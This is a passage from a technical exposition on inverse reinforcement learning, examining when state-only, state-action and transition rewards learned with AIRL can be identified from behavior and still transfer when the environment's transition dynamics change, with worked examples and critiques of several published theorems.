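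Random transitions create a different difficulty, because f may not be able to match the advantage on every transition. Suppose that an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 4 and to a state worth 6. The advantage contains the average, γ × 5, whichever state the agent reaches. With h = V, the term γh(s') is instead γ × 4 half the time and γ × 6 the other half. To equal the advantage on both transitions, f would need an h with the same value at both states, and such an h may not fit the agent's other choices. Fu and colleagues suggest treating f in this case as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. Kang discusses a 2024 variant by Zhan, Wu and co-workers, which replaces h(s') with its expected value under a learned model of the environment. The discriminator can then fit the advantage, up to errors in the model, but this doesn't show that the solution is unique.

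### Random transitions need a stronger condition

Linked states are not enough when transitions are random. The proof of Theorem 5.1 relies on the step that if the expected next value of f is the same for every action, then f is the same at all the next states of s. This step is valid if each action leads to one state. If an action can lead to several states, only the averages have to agree, and they can agree even when f differs between those states.

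Cao and colleagues give the exact requirement in their Corollary 3. Provided that some state-only reward fits the policy, the data identify it up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only functions v for which

Σₛ' T(s'|s,a) v(s') = Σₛ' T(s'|s,b) v(s')

at every state s and for every pair of actions a and b. If only constants pass, the proof above goes through. If a non-constant v passes, then v(s) − γ Σₛ' T(s'|s,a) v(s') doesn't depend on the action, so we can add it to r(s) without changing the policy. This addition isn't a constant. It is at least (1 − γ) times the maximum of v where v is highest, and at most (1 − γ) times the minimum where v is lowest.

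A small example shows that this requirement differs from the linked-states condition. It has three states and two actions, and the next state depends only on the action.

| | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Second action | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Every state can lead to all three, so all states are linked. But the two expected values of v differ by 0.3 × [v(1) − v(3)], which is zero whenever v(1) = v(3), whatever v(2) is. The reward in state 2 is therefore undetermined, because the agent enters that state with probability 0.3 whichever action it takes. With γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and rewards of +1 in state 1 and −1 in state 3, the agent takes the first action 63% of the time, whether the reward in state 2 is 10 or −10. If a new kernel then offers an action that leads straight to state 2, the learned reward may make that action look much better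 or much worse than it is.

Cao and colleagues also give an extreme case, an environment with a single action that can lead from any state to any other. All states are linked, but an observer learns nothing about the reward because the agent never makes a choice.

In the three-state table, suppose there were a third action with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Comparing it with the first action would give another equation, which together with v(1) = v(3) would make all three values of v equal. The action would need to be available in only one of the states.

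How much the third action changes the odds still matters in practice. Suppose it raises the probability of state 2 only from 0.3 to 0.301 and divides the rest equally between the other two states. The exact condition holds, so with perfect knowledge of the policy we could compute the reward in state 2 by dividing a difference in log choice probabilities by 0.9 × 0.001. But an error of 0.01 in that difference, which is typical after about 50,000 observed choices, becomes an error of about 11 in the reward. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take nearly 600 million choices. Cao and colleagues point out more generally that a system of equations can have a unique solution and still be too sensitive to estimation error to be useful.

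Their Corollary 4 gives two cases in which the simpler linked-states check is correct, meaning that the observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. The first is a deterministic environment. The second is an environment where each state has as many actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities as it has possible next states. Independence means that no action's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others'. The table's two actions don't meet this condition because there are three possible next states.

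An environment can also meet the exact condition with fewer actions, because different states can give different equations. With n states and k actions, there are n(k − 1) equations for the n − 1 unknown differences between values. For example, 16 states and 4 actions give 48 equations for 15 unknowns. This is usually enough unless the transitions follow a regular pattern, as they do in the table.

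The same equations can also test the premise that the true reward is state-only. By Theorem 5 of Cao and colleagues, some state-only reward fits the observed policy if and only if there is a function v such that, for all states and actions,

λ log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ) = γ Σₛ' [T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,b)] v(s')

The left side is the agent's measured preference between two actions, and the right side is the difference in value between the states they lead to. If two actions lead to the same state and the agent clearly prefers one, no v solves the equation and the observer can reject the premise.

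Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. The three-state example supplies only one equation, 1.8 = 0.9 × [v(A) − v(B)], which always has a solution, so even an agent whose reward depends only on the lever passes. With 100 states and 5 actions, there are 400 equations for 100 values, so a false premise is much more likely to show up. Estimated policies never satisfy the equations exactly, so Cao and colleagues suggest taking the v with the smallest total squared error. In a sense, this gives the reward that depends least on the action among those that fit.

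### Must a robust reward be state-only?

Theorem 5.1 gives conditions under which a state-only reward transfers. Conversely, according to Theorem 5.2 in the same paper, a reward r'(s,a,s') that gives the right policy under every transition kernel must be a function of the state alone. If this were true in general, anyone who wanted a robust reward would have to use the state-only form.

The theorem is narrower than its wording in the main text suggests, because the appendix assumes that the true reward is state-only. Without this assumption the claim fails, since a true reward that includes action penalties depends on the action and still gives the right policy under every transition kernel.

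Even with a state-only truth, the theorem is false as written. Consider

r'(s,a,s') = r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

for any non-constant Φ. This is potential shaping, so it preserves the optimal policy under every kernel, yet it depends on the next state.

In the appendix proof, Fu and colleagues take the three-state example, move the reward from the rooms to the levers, swap the destinations and observe that the policy is now wrong. This proves that one action-dependent reward fails to transfer, but not that every reward containing a or s' does.

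A corrected version is easy to derive. Let d(s,a,s') be the difference between a robust reward and the true state-only reward. Consider a kernel under which every action at s leads to s'. The true reward makes all these actions equally good, so d cannot depend on the action, and we can write it as d(s,s'). Next, let two actions at s lead to different states x and y, and let every action at x and y lead on to the same state z. The agent's preference at s stays correct only if

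d(s,x) + γd(x,z) = d(s,y) + γd(y,z)

This holds for all s, x, y and z only if d is potential shaping plus a constant. So when the true reward is state-only, the robust rewards are the true reward and its shaped versions, with or without an added constant. A reward of the form r(s,a) cannot depend on s', so the potential must be constant. The conclusion of Theorem 5.2 is therefore correct for state-action rewards, provided that the true reward is state-only.

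The demand for robustness therefore doesn't rule out transition rewards, although data from one environment don't show which of the fitting ones is robust.

### Attempts to replace the linked-states condition

Several researchers have complained that the linked-states condition is idealized or hard to verify, and that AIRL's rewards transfer poorly in some experiments. In response, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose a different condition in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They average the transition kernel over the demonstrator's action probabilities, which gives a matrix P of the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the demonstrator's policy. With n states, they require P − I to have rank n − 1, where I is the identity matrix. Rank is the number of linearly independent rows, and n − 1 is the maximum for P − I because each of its rows sums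 to zero.

This condition doesn't guarantee that the reward can be recovered. In the three-state example, under P, the agent moves from S to room A with probability 0.86 or room B with probability 0.14, and from either room back to S. P − I has rank 2, so the example meets the condition. Yet we can add 5 to the reward in S and subtract 4.5 in the rooms without changing behavior.

An environment can also fail the condition even though the reward can be recovered. Zhang and colleagues argue that linked states are not enough, using a three-state matrix P as an example. The middle state leads to each of the three states with probability 1/3, and the agent never leaves either outer state, so P − I has rank 1. But suppose the middle state has three actions, each always leading to a different state, and the agent uses them equally often. The environment is then deterministic and all its states are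 linked, so the observer can recover the reward up to a constant. If the middle state instead has a single action with a random outcome, the observer learns nothing about the reward. P is the same in both cases, so no test on P alone can distinguish them.

The error is in averaging over actions. The proof of Theorem 5.1 depends on an equation that must hold for each action separately, but averaging leaves only one equation per state. For γ below 1, the averaged equations have a solution f for any change to the reward, so they don't rule out any change. The argument for the rank condition then sets the change in reward to zero and shows that f is nearly constant when γ is close to 1, which covers only the case where the two rewards were already equal.

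In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that the training algorithm can spoil the reward. They prove that AIRL combined with soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains an agent with an entropy bonus, returns a reward with an extra term that depends on the demonstrator's policy, and therefore on the training kernel. They recommend learning the reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which they treat as maximizing reward without an entropy bonus, and using SAC only to train the agent in the new environment.

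Their proof assumes that the demonstrator maximizes reward without an entropy bonus, while the learner's model includes one. If both have the same bonus, the extra term cancels. They present Theorem 5.1 as a result about agents without the bonus, although the proof in the appendix to the AIRL paper uses the soft maximum throughout. Their result actually shows that a wrong model of the demonstrator's randomness can cause errors in the learned reward, a risk for any method based on entropy-regularized policies.

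Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the rank condition, call it necessary and sufficient as γ approaches 1, and ask how often large environments meet it. Since the true kernel is usually unknown, they draw each row of P at random, with all possible sets of next-state probabilities equally likely. They then study the singular values of P − I, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches or shrinks vectors in different directions. One singular value is zero, and as the number of states grows, all the others approach 1 with high probability. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states show the same pattern. The result also holds with a limited number of known obstacles, though the singular values move away from 1 as a barrier in a simulated maze gets wider.

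They conclude from this that AIRL's requirements hold naturally in large environments, and that poor transfer comes from the training algorithm. Unlike in their earlier paper, they now attribute the problem to the variance of SAC's updates, which arises because SAC reuses data from older policies. They again recommend PPO for learning the reward. Unstable updates could well keep AIRL from reaching the point where f equals the advantage, but they don't affect which rewards fit the demonstrator's policy.

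The random-matrix result has the same weakness as the rank condition. When the agent can jump from any state to any of 900 others with small random probabilities, the entries of P are tiny, so the singular values near 1 come almost entirely from subtracting I. They don't measure the differences between actions that identify a state-only reward.

The optimistic conclusion holds for such environments, but for a different reason. If two actions have independently drawn random kernels, comparing them gives n equations for n − 1 unknown differences in value, and with probability one only constant functions satisfy them all. These environments therefore meet the exact condition of Cao and colleagues. However, two actions that each scatter the agent almost evenly over 900 states have nearly the same next-state distribution, so the estimates would be highly sensitive to error.

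Mazes and robots are also far from random in this sense. From any position, an agent can reach only a few neighboring ones, and that kind of regular movement left the chessboard grid's reward undetermined.

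## What state-only rewards cannot represent

The case for state-only rewards assumes that the demonstrator cares only about states. Many demonstrators also care about the actions they take to reach those states. Drivers care about fuel costs, nurses try to be gentle, and most people avoid effort when they can. A learner restricted to r(s) can't represent these preferences, but it can often still fit the behavior, in which case the error shows up only when the dynamics change.

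### Preferences that depend on more than the state

Under a state-only reward, an entropy-regularized agent picks two actions equally often if they have the same next-state probabilities, whatever numbers r(s) contains.

State-only rewards cannot represent penalties that depend on the action. A robot arm can reach for a cup smoothly or with a jerk, for example, so a penalty on the torque it uses needs r(s,a). Some penalties also depend on what happens next. A bidder who offers 50 for a painting pays only if she wins, so representing her payment needs r(s,a,s'). A reward of the form r(s,a) could store only her average payment, which would be wrong as soon as her chance of winning changed.

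People also prefer some actions to others that have the same result. A clerk can refuse a request politely or rudely, and the file closes either way. A state-action reward can give the polite refusal a higher value. A state-only reward gives both refusals the same value, so a clerk who maximizes it and breaks ties at random will be rude half the time.

Other preferences concern how an outcome came about. A patient ends up in the chair whether the nurse carries her or pushes her, so a reward that depends only on that state can't tell the two apart. r(s,a) can, if one action covers the whole move and always succeeds. If pushing sometimes fails, and we mind a forced move more than a failed attempt, we need r(s,a,s'). Sometimes the relevant event happened several steps earlier. Two surgeons may perform the same operation with the same result, though one patient signed a consent form last week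 and the other refused. None of the three forms can separate these cases unless the state includes a record of the consent.

| Preference | Narrowest form that can express it under changing dynamics |
|---|---|
| Use less torque | r(s,a) |
| Pay less for a painting, with payment due only on winning | r(s,a,s') |
| Refuse politely rather than rudely | r(s,a) |
| Carry the patient rather than push her, if both always work | r(s,a) |
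| Avoid moving the patient by force, if force can fail | r(s,a,s') |
| Operate only with earlier consent | History, or a state that records the consent |

Even when every action has a different effect, a state-only reward can be unable to make some policies uniquely optimal. An example that Batra uses for another purpose shows this. There are two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, a and b. From state 0, action b leads to state 1 with probability 0.6 and action a with probability 0.2. From state 1, b leads back to state 1 with probability 0.5 and a with probability 0.3. Action b is therefore best in both states if state 1 has the higher reward, and a is best in both if state 0 does. This means a state-only reward can make only two of the four deterministic policies uniquely optimal, and neither takes different actions in the two states. A state-action reward can single out any of the four by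 assigning a reward of 1 to the prescribed action in each state and 0 to the other.

### Preferences that no single-step reward can express

State, state-action and transition rewards are all Markov rewards, meaning that they depend only on the current step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) examines whether such rewards can express three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of paths of a fixed length. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes two-state examples of tasks that no Markov reward captures. In one, the acceptable policies are exactly those that take different actions in the two states.

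For instance, suppose a nurse gives two injections and should use a different arm for each. Left then right is fine, and so is right then left. Any reward that adds up step by step gives

return(left, right) + return(right, left) = return(left, left) + return(right, right)

because both sides contain the same four rewards. If the two acceptable plans have the same return, at least one of the plans that use the same arm twice does just as well. A transition reward doesn't help, since the next state is the same whichever arm the nurse uses.

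*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a related result by giving an environment and a ranking of policies that Markov rewards can't produce, with or without a regularization term. Reward machines and linear temporal logic can both produce the ranking. A reward machine is a reward function with a small memory that changes as events occur, and linear temporal logic uses formulas to specify what must happen eventually or always.

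Moving from r(s) to r(s,a) solves only part of the problem, because the nurse's task also requires remembering which arm she used first. Once the state includes that arm, r(s,a) can reward her for using the other one.

### How action costs end up in the wrong place

If the action explanation is true in the three-state example, a state-only learner still fits the behavior perfectly. However, it assigns 2 more reward to A than to B, so it chooses the wrong lever after the swap.

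Real demonstrators often care about both the destination and the effort. Suppose the true reward is d higher in room A than in room B, and lever a is stiff, so that pulling it reduces the reward by c relative to pulling lever b. The observed gap between the two levers is then 0.9d − c. A state-only learner can attribute this gap only to the rooms, so it infers that their rewards differ by d − c/0.9.

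After the swap, the true advantage of lever a over lever b is −0.9d − c. Under the learned reward, it is −0.9d + c, which is too high by 2c. The learner still chooses the correct lever if the cost c is small, but it chooses the wrong one if c is larger than 0.9d, as in the table, where d = 2 and c = 3.

| | True reward | Learned state-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in A minus reward in B | +2 | −1.33 |
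| Extra cost of lever a | 3 | 0 |
| Probability of a, original kernel | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Probability of a, destinations swapped | 0.01 | 0.77 |

Before the swap, the demonstrator prefers room A but mostly avoids it because the lever that leads there is so stiff. The learner infers that A is the worse room. After the swap, the stiff lever leads to B, and the learner usually pulls it to reach the room that the demonstrator liked less.

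A misplaced penalty can also remain after its cause is gone. Suppose a delivery robot can reach an office by a ramp and a landing or by a corridor and a hall. Both routes take the same number of steps, but taking the ramp earns 2 less reward because it requires more effort. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, a state-only learner gives the landing a reward 2 / 0.9, or about 2.22, lower than the hall's. If a lift that takes no effort then replaces the ramp, the robot should use the two routes equally often, but with the learned reward it takes the lift only 12% of the time.

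### Testing whether any state-only reward fits

In larger environments, such mistakes may be detectable from the data. A policy passes the test in Theorem 5 of Cao and colleagues only if a single set of state values v accounts for every measured preference between actions. With 16 states and 4 actions, this gives 48 equations in 15 unknowns. The policies that some state-only reward can produce therefore form a set of at most 15 dimensions in a 48-dimensional space, so a policy chosen at random fails the test with probability one.

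Some of the equations are easy to check by hand. Suppose a robot moves on a four-by-four grid and stays in place when it bumps into a wall. Each corner provides one check, because two of the moves there leave the robot where it is. In the top left corner, those moves are up and left, so an observer can reject the premise if the robot chooses "up" 30% of the time and "left" 10% of the time there.

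Other violations appear only when we compare choices made in different places. Suppose transitions are deterministic and one junction offers a choice between rooms A and B, another between B and C, and a third between A and C. If an agent's measured preference is 1 for A over B and 1 for B over C, then under a state-only reward it must be 2 for A over C. If the agent instead chooses A and C equally often at the third junction, no state-only reward can explain its choices.

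The observer doesn't need to know λ or γ to run the test, because multiplying all the values v by a suitable number makes up for a wrong guess about either, so a wrong guess can't explain a failure. She does need to account for sampling noise. The policies that pass have log ratios of choice probabilities that are linear in the next-state probabilities, which is a conditional logit model. She can fit this model to the record of choices and compare it with a model that leaves every action probability free. If the premise is true, the record is long and the kernel is known, twice the difference in log-likelihood approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 48 − 15 = 33 degrees of freedom, and exceeds about 47 only 5% of the time.

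A failed test shows that no state-only reward explains the choices under the assumed kernel and model of randomness. An action cost is one possible reason. Other possible reasons are that the demonstrator makes more mistakes in some states than in others, has false beliefs about where the actions lead, or could see something missing from the observer's record, such as a battery gauge. Even if the reason is an action cost, the test doesn't measure its size, and the least-squares fit that Cao and colleagues suggest can still attribute part of the cost to the states.

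A reward that depends on the action can also pass the test. Since two rewards with the same policy differ by absorbed shaping, a state-action reward passes exactly when we can write it as

r(s,a) = f(s) + Σₛ' T(s'|s,a) g(s')

for some functions f and g. The first term is the same for every action, and the second works like a toll for entering the next state. An action cost with this pattern passes however large the environment is. The ramp is an example. If it is the only way onto the landing, its cost looks exactly like a toll for arriving there, and no amount of data from that building can show the difference.

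A perfectly efficient electric car is another example. It uses energy in proportion to the height it climbs and recovers all of it on the way down, so its energy use depends only on the heights of its current and next positions and can be written as the sum of a state term and a toll. The car's choices would pass the test on any road network, even though the driver cares about energy, not altitude.

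### Adding the missing variables to the state

A defender of state-only rewards can reply that the state was too small. If battery use matters, the designer should include the battery level in the state. This works, and the required reward is simple. Let bₜ be the battery level at step t. Penalizing each unit of battery use by 1 gives a reward of bₜ₊₁ − bₜ at that step. Summing over the whole path gives

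Σₜ γᵗ (bₜ₊₁ − bₜ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) Σₜ γᵗ bₜ − b₀/γ

The last term depends only on the starting level, which the policy can't change. The penalty on battery use is therefore equivalent to a state reward of (1 − γ)/γ times the battery level. With γ = 0.9, this is about 0.11 per unit at every step. Saving a unit now adds about 0.11 to the reward at each later step, and these additions have a discounted total of exactly 1, the same as the penalty for using the unit. The equality holds along every path, so the state reward stays correct under any transition kernel.

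The formula doesn't stay correct when the discount factor changes. At γ = 0.99, the right coefficient is about 0.01, so a reward learned at γ = 0.9 would overvalue the battery by a factor of 11. The formula also treats recharging as a gain. If the real concern is wear on the motor, which recharging doesn't undo, the state needs a counter of total energy use, and the reward is −(1 − γ)/γ times the counter. Because the counter never goes down, the agent never returns to a state once it has used any energy, so an observer who estimates a separate policy for each state would have few repeated choices to count.

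The larger state also has to satisfy the conditions for recovering a state-only reward. Suppose every action drains exactly one unit and the robot can't recharge. The robot can reach a state with level 7 only from a state with level 8, so states with different battery levels are never linked. We therefore can't infer from its behavior how much it values a full battery compared with an empty one. This makes no difference in training, where all actions drain the battery equally, but it matters if a new environment has a more efficient action. If actions in training use different amounts of energy, some of the levels become linked.

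Designers usually have no variable that measures effort, discomfort or rudeness to add to the state. A more mechanical solution is to store the last action in the state. A penalty of c for an action then becomes a reward of −c/γ in the next state, which records that action. If the penalty also depends on the state in which the agent acted, the designer can store that state too. With both stored, state-only rewards can express everything that state-action rewards could.

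Unfortunately, the ambiguity returns as well. With n original states and k actions in each, storing the last action gives nk enlarged states. A shaping potential v on these states can hide inside a state-only reward if its expected next value is the same for every action. The stored action doesn't affect where the agent goes next, so each original state contributes only k − 1 different equations. There are n(k − 1) equations for nk unknown values, and at least

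nk − n(k − 1) = n

numbers remain free. This is one for each original state, as many as a state-action reward had in the first place. With 16 states and 4 actions, there are 64 values and 48 equations, which leaves at least 16 numbers free, and only one of them is the harmless constant. Storing the previous state too adds more unknown values but no new equations.

In the three-state example, the agent enters room A only after pulling lever a during training, and room B only after pulling lever b. A state-only reward on the enlarged states must make "A after lever a" better than "B after lever b" by 2. After the swap, the agent meets "B after lever a" and "A after lever b", which never occurred in training, so the training data don't determine their rewards and the ambiguity remains. Assigning those rewards by room amounts to choosing the state explanation, while assigning them by lever amounts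 to choosing the action explanation.

Adding the battery level to the state helps because the agent values battery charge, and physical events still determine that level in the new environment. Storing the last action in the state only moves information about the action from the reward function's action argument to its state argument.

### Are actions only means to an end?

Another argument for state-only rewards is that a learner should ignore rewards for actions even if it could recover them. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) study a learner whose transition dynamics differ from the demonstrator's. Following earlier work on imitation under such differences, they argue that the learner shouldn't imitate the demonstrator's actions, because the actions needed to reach a goal change with the dynamics. They argue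 that it shouldn't recover rewards for actions either, because how good an action is also depends on the dynamics.

*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) recommends state-action rewards for imitation and state-only rewards for transfer, calling the latter "insensitive" to changes in the dynamics. The later version, *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (Zeng, Hong and Garcia, 2024), claims only that preferences over states are less sensitive to the dynamics behind the demonstrations. It gives healthcare and autonomous driving as areas where copying an expert can go wrong because the expert and the learner face different dynamics.

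This argument is convincing when the demonstrator really does treat actions as means, like the driver who turns left only to reach a destination.

But the argument infers an action's reward from its quality, which is a different quantity. An action's quality is its Q value, which depends on the transition kernel through the states that follow, while r(s,a) doesn't depend on those states. If a motor uses 3 units of energy to produce a certain torque, it uses 3 units wherever the torque moves the robot. Viano and colleagues are right to distrust a learned action reward, since it may contain absorbed shaping. That is a reason to doubt that the data can identify the reward, but the demonstrator may still have preferences about actions.

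When such preferences exist, a state-only estimate can depend very heavily on the training dynamics. In the three-state example, if the action explanation is true, a learner that observes the agent only after the swap infers that B is better than A by 2, the reverse of what it would infer from the agent's behavior before the swap.

Sensitivity can arise even when the true reward is state-only, if the learner doesn't know the demonstrator's kernel. Viano and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a good state and another to a bad state, and the agent stays wherever it arrives. In the demonstrator's environment, the good action sometimes leads to the bad state instead, say 10% of the time, but in the learner's environment it never fails. A standard learner tries to match how often the demonstrator visited each state, so it takes the bad action 10% of the time. With rewards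 of +1 and −1 and γ = 0.9, this lowers its return from 9 to 7.2. Their robust method avoids the loss by training the learner against an opponent that sometimes takes control and makes the worst possible move.

Their guarantees also depend on the state-only premise. If the true reward is state-only, a learner that visits each state as often as the demonstrator gets the same return. If the reward also depends on the action, the learner's return may differ. Suppose two actions always lead to the same next state, but one has a reward of 0 and the other a reward of −1. The demonstrator always takes the first. A learner that matches the demonstrator's state visits and otherwise acts as randomly as possible takes each action half the time. It loses 0.5 per step on average, or 5 in total at γ = 0.9, even if its transition kernel is identical to the demonstrator's. The gridworld experiments of Viano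 and colleagues couldn't reveal this problem, because their true rewards depend only on the agent's position.

The state-only form has a practical advantage that doesn't depend on this argument, because it can work with demonstrations that contain no actions, such as recordings of someone's position. The learning algorithm of Zeng and colleagues adjusts the reward by comparing demonstrated paths with the agent's own paths, and with r(s) it needs only the states on each path. When actions are available, leaving them out of the reward can lower performance even without transfer. The state-only version of their algorithm scored lower than the state-action version on all five of their simulated robot tasks. If several actions can lead to the same state, a record without actions also makes it harder to check whether the state-only premise is true.

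A better reason for not wanting action rewards to transfer is that they may also reflect the demonstrator's physical limits. A warehouse worker avoids heavy boxes because lifting them hurts her back, but a robot has no such problem. We would like the robot to learn which boxes need moving and ignore the worker's pain. A state-only learner can explain her behavior by giving a low reward to states in which someone is holding a heavy box, and the robot will then avoid heavy boxes too. To discard the penalty for lifting, the learner first has to separate it from the rewards for states. This requires both a reward that can depend on the action and some further assumption or data to identify the penalty.

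## What behavior leaves open about transition rewards

Behavior contains too little information to determine the values of a transition reward r(s,a,s'), the broadest of the three forms. A transition reward has separate values for the pain of lifting a box, the benefit of having moved it and the damage if it falls on the way. This makes it a natural choice when a learner limited to state rewards would wrongly attribute the pain of lifting to states.

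### What the broadest form offers

Suppose the skipper of a fishing boat decides every morning whether to go out or stay in the harbor. If she goes out, she comes back with full or empty nets, and either way she starts from the harbor again the next morning. Full nets are worth 11 to her, and empty nets are worth −9 because she still has to pay for fuel. Staying in takes as long as going out and is worth 0.

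With even odds, a trip is worth 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9 = 1 on average. If the fish move closer and the nets come back full 90% of the time, the average rises to 9. As with the icy ramp, a transition reward gives the right average in both cases, while a state-action reward learned at even odds would still be 1 for a trip.

A transition reward can also express the bidder's payment from the previous section, which depends on both the action and its outcome. Potential shaping is harmless here too, so a learner that found the true transition reward, shaped or not, could use it under every kernel with the same γ.

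### Next-state redistribution

A second skipper doesn't need the money and enjoys being at sea, so a trip is worth 1 to her whatever she catches. The table compares the two skippers, assuming entropy-regularized policies with λ = 1.

| | Fishes for a living | Enjoys being at sea |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for full / empty nets | 11 / −9 | 1 / 1 |
| Average reward, even odds | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of going out, even odds | 0.73 | 0.73 |
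| Average reward, nets full 90% of the time | 9 | 1 |
| Average reward, nets full 10% of the time | −7 | 1 |
| Probability of going out, nets full 10% of the time | 0.001 | 0.73 |

At even odds, the two skippers behave identically, so watching them can't show which skipper has which reward. Their rewards differ by next-state redistribution, which raises the reward for some outcomes of an action and lowers it for others while keeping the average under the training kernel the same. If an outcome never occurs in training, redistribution can change its reward by any amount.

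Skalse and colleagues proved that an entropy-regularized policy determines a transition reward exactly up to next-state redistribution and potential shaping. More detailed data about decisions wouldn't help. Even if the skipper told us her exact Q values, that would remove the ambiguity from shaping but not from redistribution, because Q values depend on the reward only through its average over next states.

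*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example in which the new environment contains no new events. A robot moves on a grid whose edges wrap around. In training the floor is slippery, so the action "right" moves the robot straight right, diagonally up-right, or diagonally down-right, each with probability 1/3. The other three actions slip in the same way. In the new environment, every action always moves the robot straight in the intended direction.

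One reward that fits the description gives +1 for any move to the right, straight or diagonal, and −1 for any move to the left. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and +2 for either diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On the slippery floor, "right" earns 1 on average under both rewards, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. On the dry floor, it earns +1 under the first reward and −1 under the second, so the robot goes right under the first and left under the second.

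A state-only learner has less freedom because it must give a state the same reward however the agent got there. Suppose the skipper can also sail to a second fishing ground, where nets come back full 80% of the time, and her choices show that a trip there is worth 7 on average. If the reward depends only on the state of the nets, the equations 0.5f + 0.5e = 1 and 0.8f + 0.2e = 7 have only one solution, f = 11 and e = −9. A transition reward can have different values at each fishing ground, so 1 for both outcomes at the first and 7 for both at the second fits just as well. Observing more actions doesn't narrow down the transition reward, because each action adds its own unknowns.

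### Counting the free numbers

In an environment with 16 states and 4 actions, an entropy-regularized policy has 16 × 3 = 48 independent action probabilities, whatever form the learned reward takes.

| Form of the reward | Numbers in the reward | Fixed by behavior | Left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(s,a,s') | 1,024 | 48 | 976 |
| r(s,a) | 64 | 48 | 16 |
| r(s), if the data identify it up to a constant | 16 | 15 | 1 |

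The first row follows from a dimension count by Skalse and Abate. Redistribution leaves 15 numbers free for each of the 64 state-action pairs, 960 in total, and potential shaping adds 16. In the last row, the other 33 measurements can be used to test whether any state-only reward fits.

In a deterministic environment, all 960 free numbers are rewards for transitions that never happen in training. On the slippery grid, each action has three possible outcomes, so 128 of the free numbers concern transitions that the observer sees all the time.

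The count of 48 also depends on the entropy bonus. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) showed that if the demonstrator has a different kind of bonus or must respect safety constraints, behavior may not identify even a state-action reward up to shaping.

Using state-action rewards loses nothing as long as the transition kernel stays fixed. For these rewards, it has been proved that guaranteeing transfer to new kernels requires identifying the true reward up to a constant. If the true reward also depends on the next state, even knowing the state-action reward exactly isn't enough. For example, we could know that a fishing trip is worth exactly 1 on average at even odds and still not know whether the skipper should go out when the odds change.

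### Why transfer has no guarantee

Skalse and colleagues show that, for any true reward, training kernel, new kernel and list of target numbers, one for each state-action pair, there is a reward with two properties. It differs from the true reward only by next-state redistribution under the training kernel, and its average under the new kernel equals the target at every pair whose next-state probabilities have changed. Skalse and Abate restate this result as their Lemma 114.

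The proof needs two equations for each such pair. The rewards for the possible next states must have the right average under the old probabilities and the target average under the new ones. Two different lists of probabilities can't be multiples of each other, since each sums to 1, so the equations are independent and always have a solution. For instance, suppose we want a trip to look worth −5 when the nets come back full 90% of the time, although it was worth 1 at even odds. We solve

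0.5x + 0.5y = 1

0.9x + 0.1y = −5

and get x = −6.5 for full nets and y = 8.5 for empty ones. A learner with these rewards explains the training data perfectly and stays in the harbor when the fishing is best.

Two rewards can fit the same data and yet have different optimal policies under a new transition kernel (Skalse and Abate, Theorem 52). This holds if next-state redistribution under the training kernel never changes the data, and the new kernel differs from the training kernel for at least one state and action. The proof also assumes at least two actions in every state. The condition on the data holds for entropy-regularized policies, optimal policies and anything else computable from Q values.

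Theorem 53 quantifies how much rewards that fit the same data can disagree after the kernel changes. It uses a distance between rewards that is 0 when they rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite ways. For any data and any change in the kernel, however small, some pair of fitting rewards has a distance arbitrarily close to 1.

The theorems rule out guarantees for unrestricted transition rewards, but modest assumptions about the size of the rewards can restore some of them, because a small change in the kernel can do great damage only if the rewards are huge. If the odds shift from even to 51:49, a trip worth 1 can look worth 9 only with rewards of 401 for full nets and −399 for empty ones. In general, the error in an action's average reward is at most the share of probability that has moved, times the spread between the largest and smallest changes that redistribution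 made to the rewards for its outcomes. For the skippers this gives 0.4 × 20 = 8, which is the gap between 9 and 1. If a designer knows that every reward lies between −1 and 1, and restricts the learned reward to the same range, the spread is at most 4, so when 2% of the probability moves, the error is at most 0.08.

They also don't determine which of the fitting rewards a learner will return. That depends on the learner's rule for choosing among them, which doesn't reflect what the skipper wants. If the learner minimizes the average squared reward, weighting each outcome by how often it occurs in the data, then for a given average it assigns every outcome the same reward, which is in effect r(s,a). If it weights all outcomes equally, it assigns larger rewards to likelier outcomes. With an average of 1 and odds of 90:10, it would choose about 1.10 and 0.12, which would give the trip an average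 reward of only 0.61 at even odds.

Skalse and colleagues point out that these theorems depend on letting the reward vary with the next state. A state-action reward can still contain absorbed shaping, but then one potential per state must account for the errors of all the actions.

### How each form responds to a new kernel

Batra studies the reverse question, in which the reward is fixed and the kernel changes. Two kernels count as equivalent for a given reward form if every reward of that form has the same optimal actions under both.

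The three forms are strictly ordered. Kernels that are equivalent for transition rewards are also equivalent for state-action rewards, and kernels that are equivalent for state-action rewards are also equivalent for state-only rewards, because each broader form includes the narrower ones. We need examples to show that neither converse holds.

Both examples below have two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, a and b. The table gives the probability that each action leads to state 1. The first pair of kernels is Batra's, and the second is a simple case constructed from his general formula.

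| | a at 0 | b at 0 | a at 1 | b at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, old kernel | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| First pair, new kernel | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
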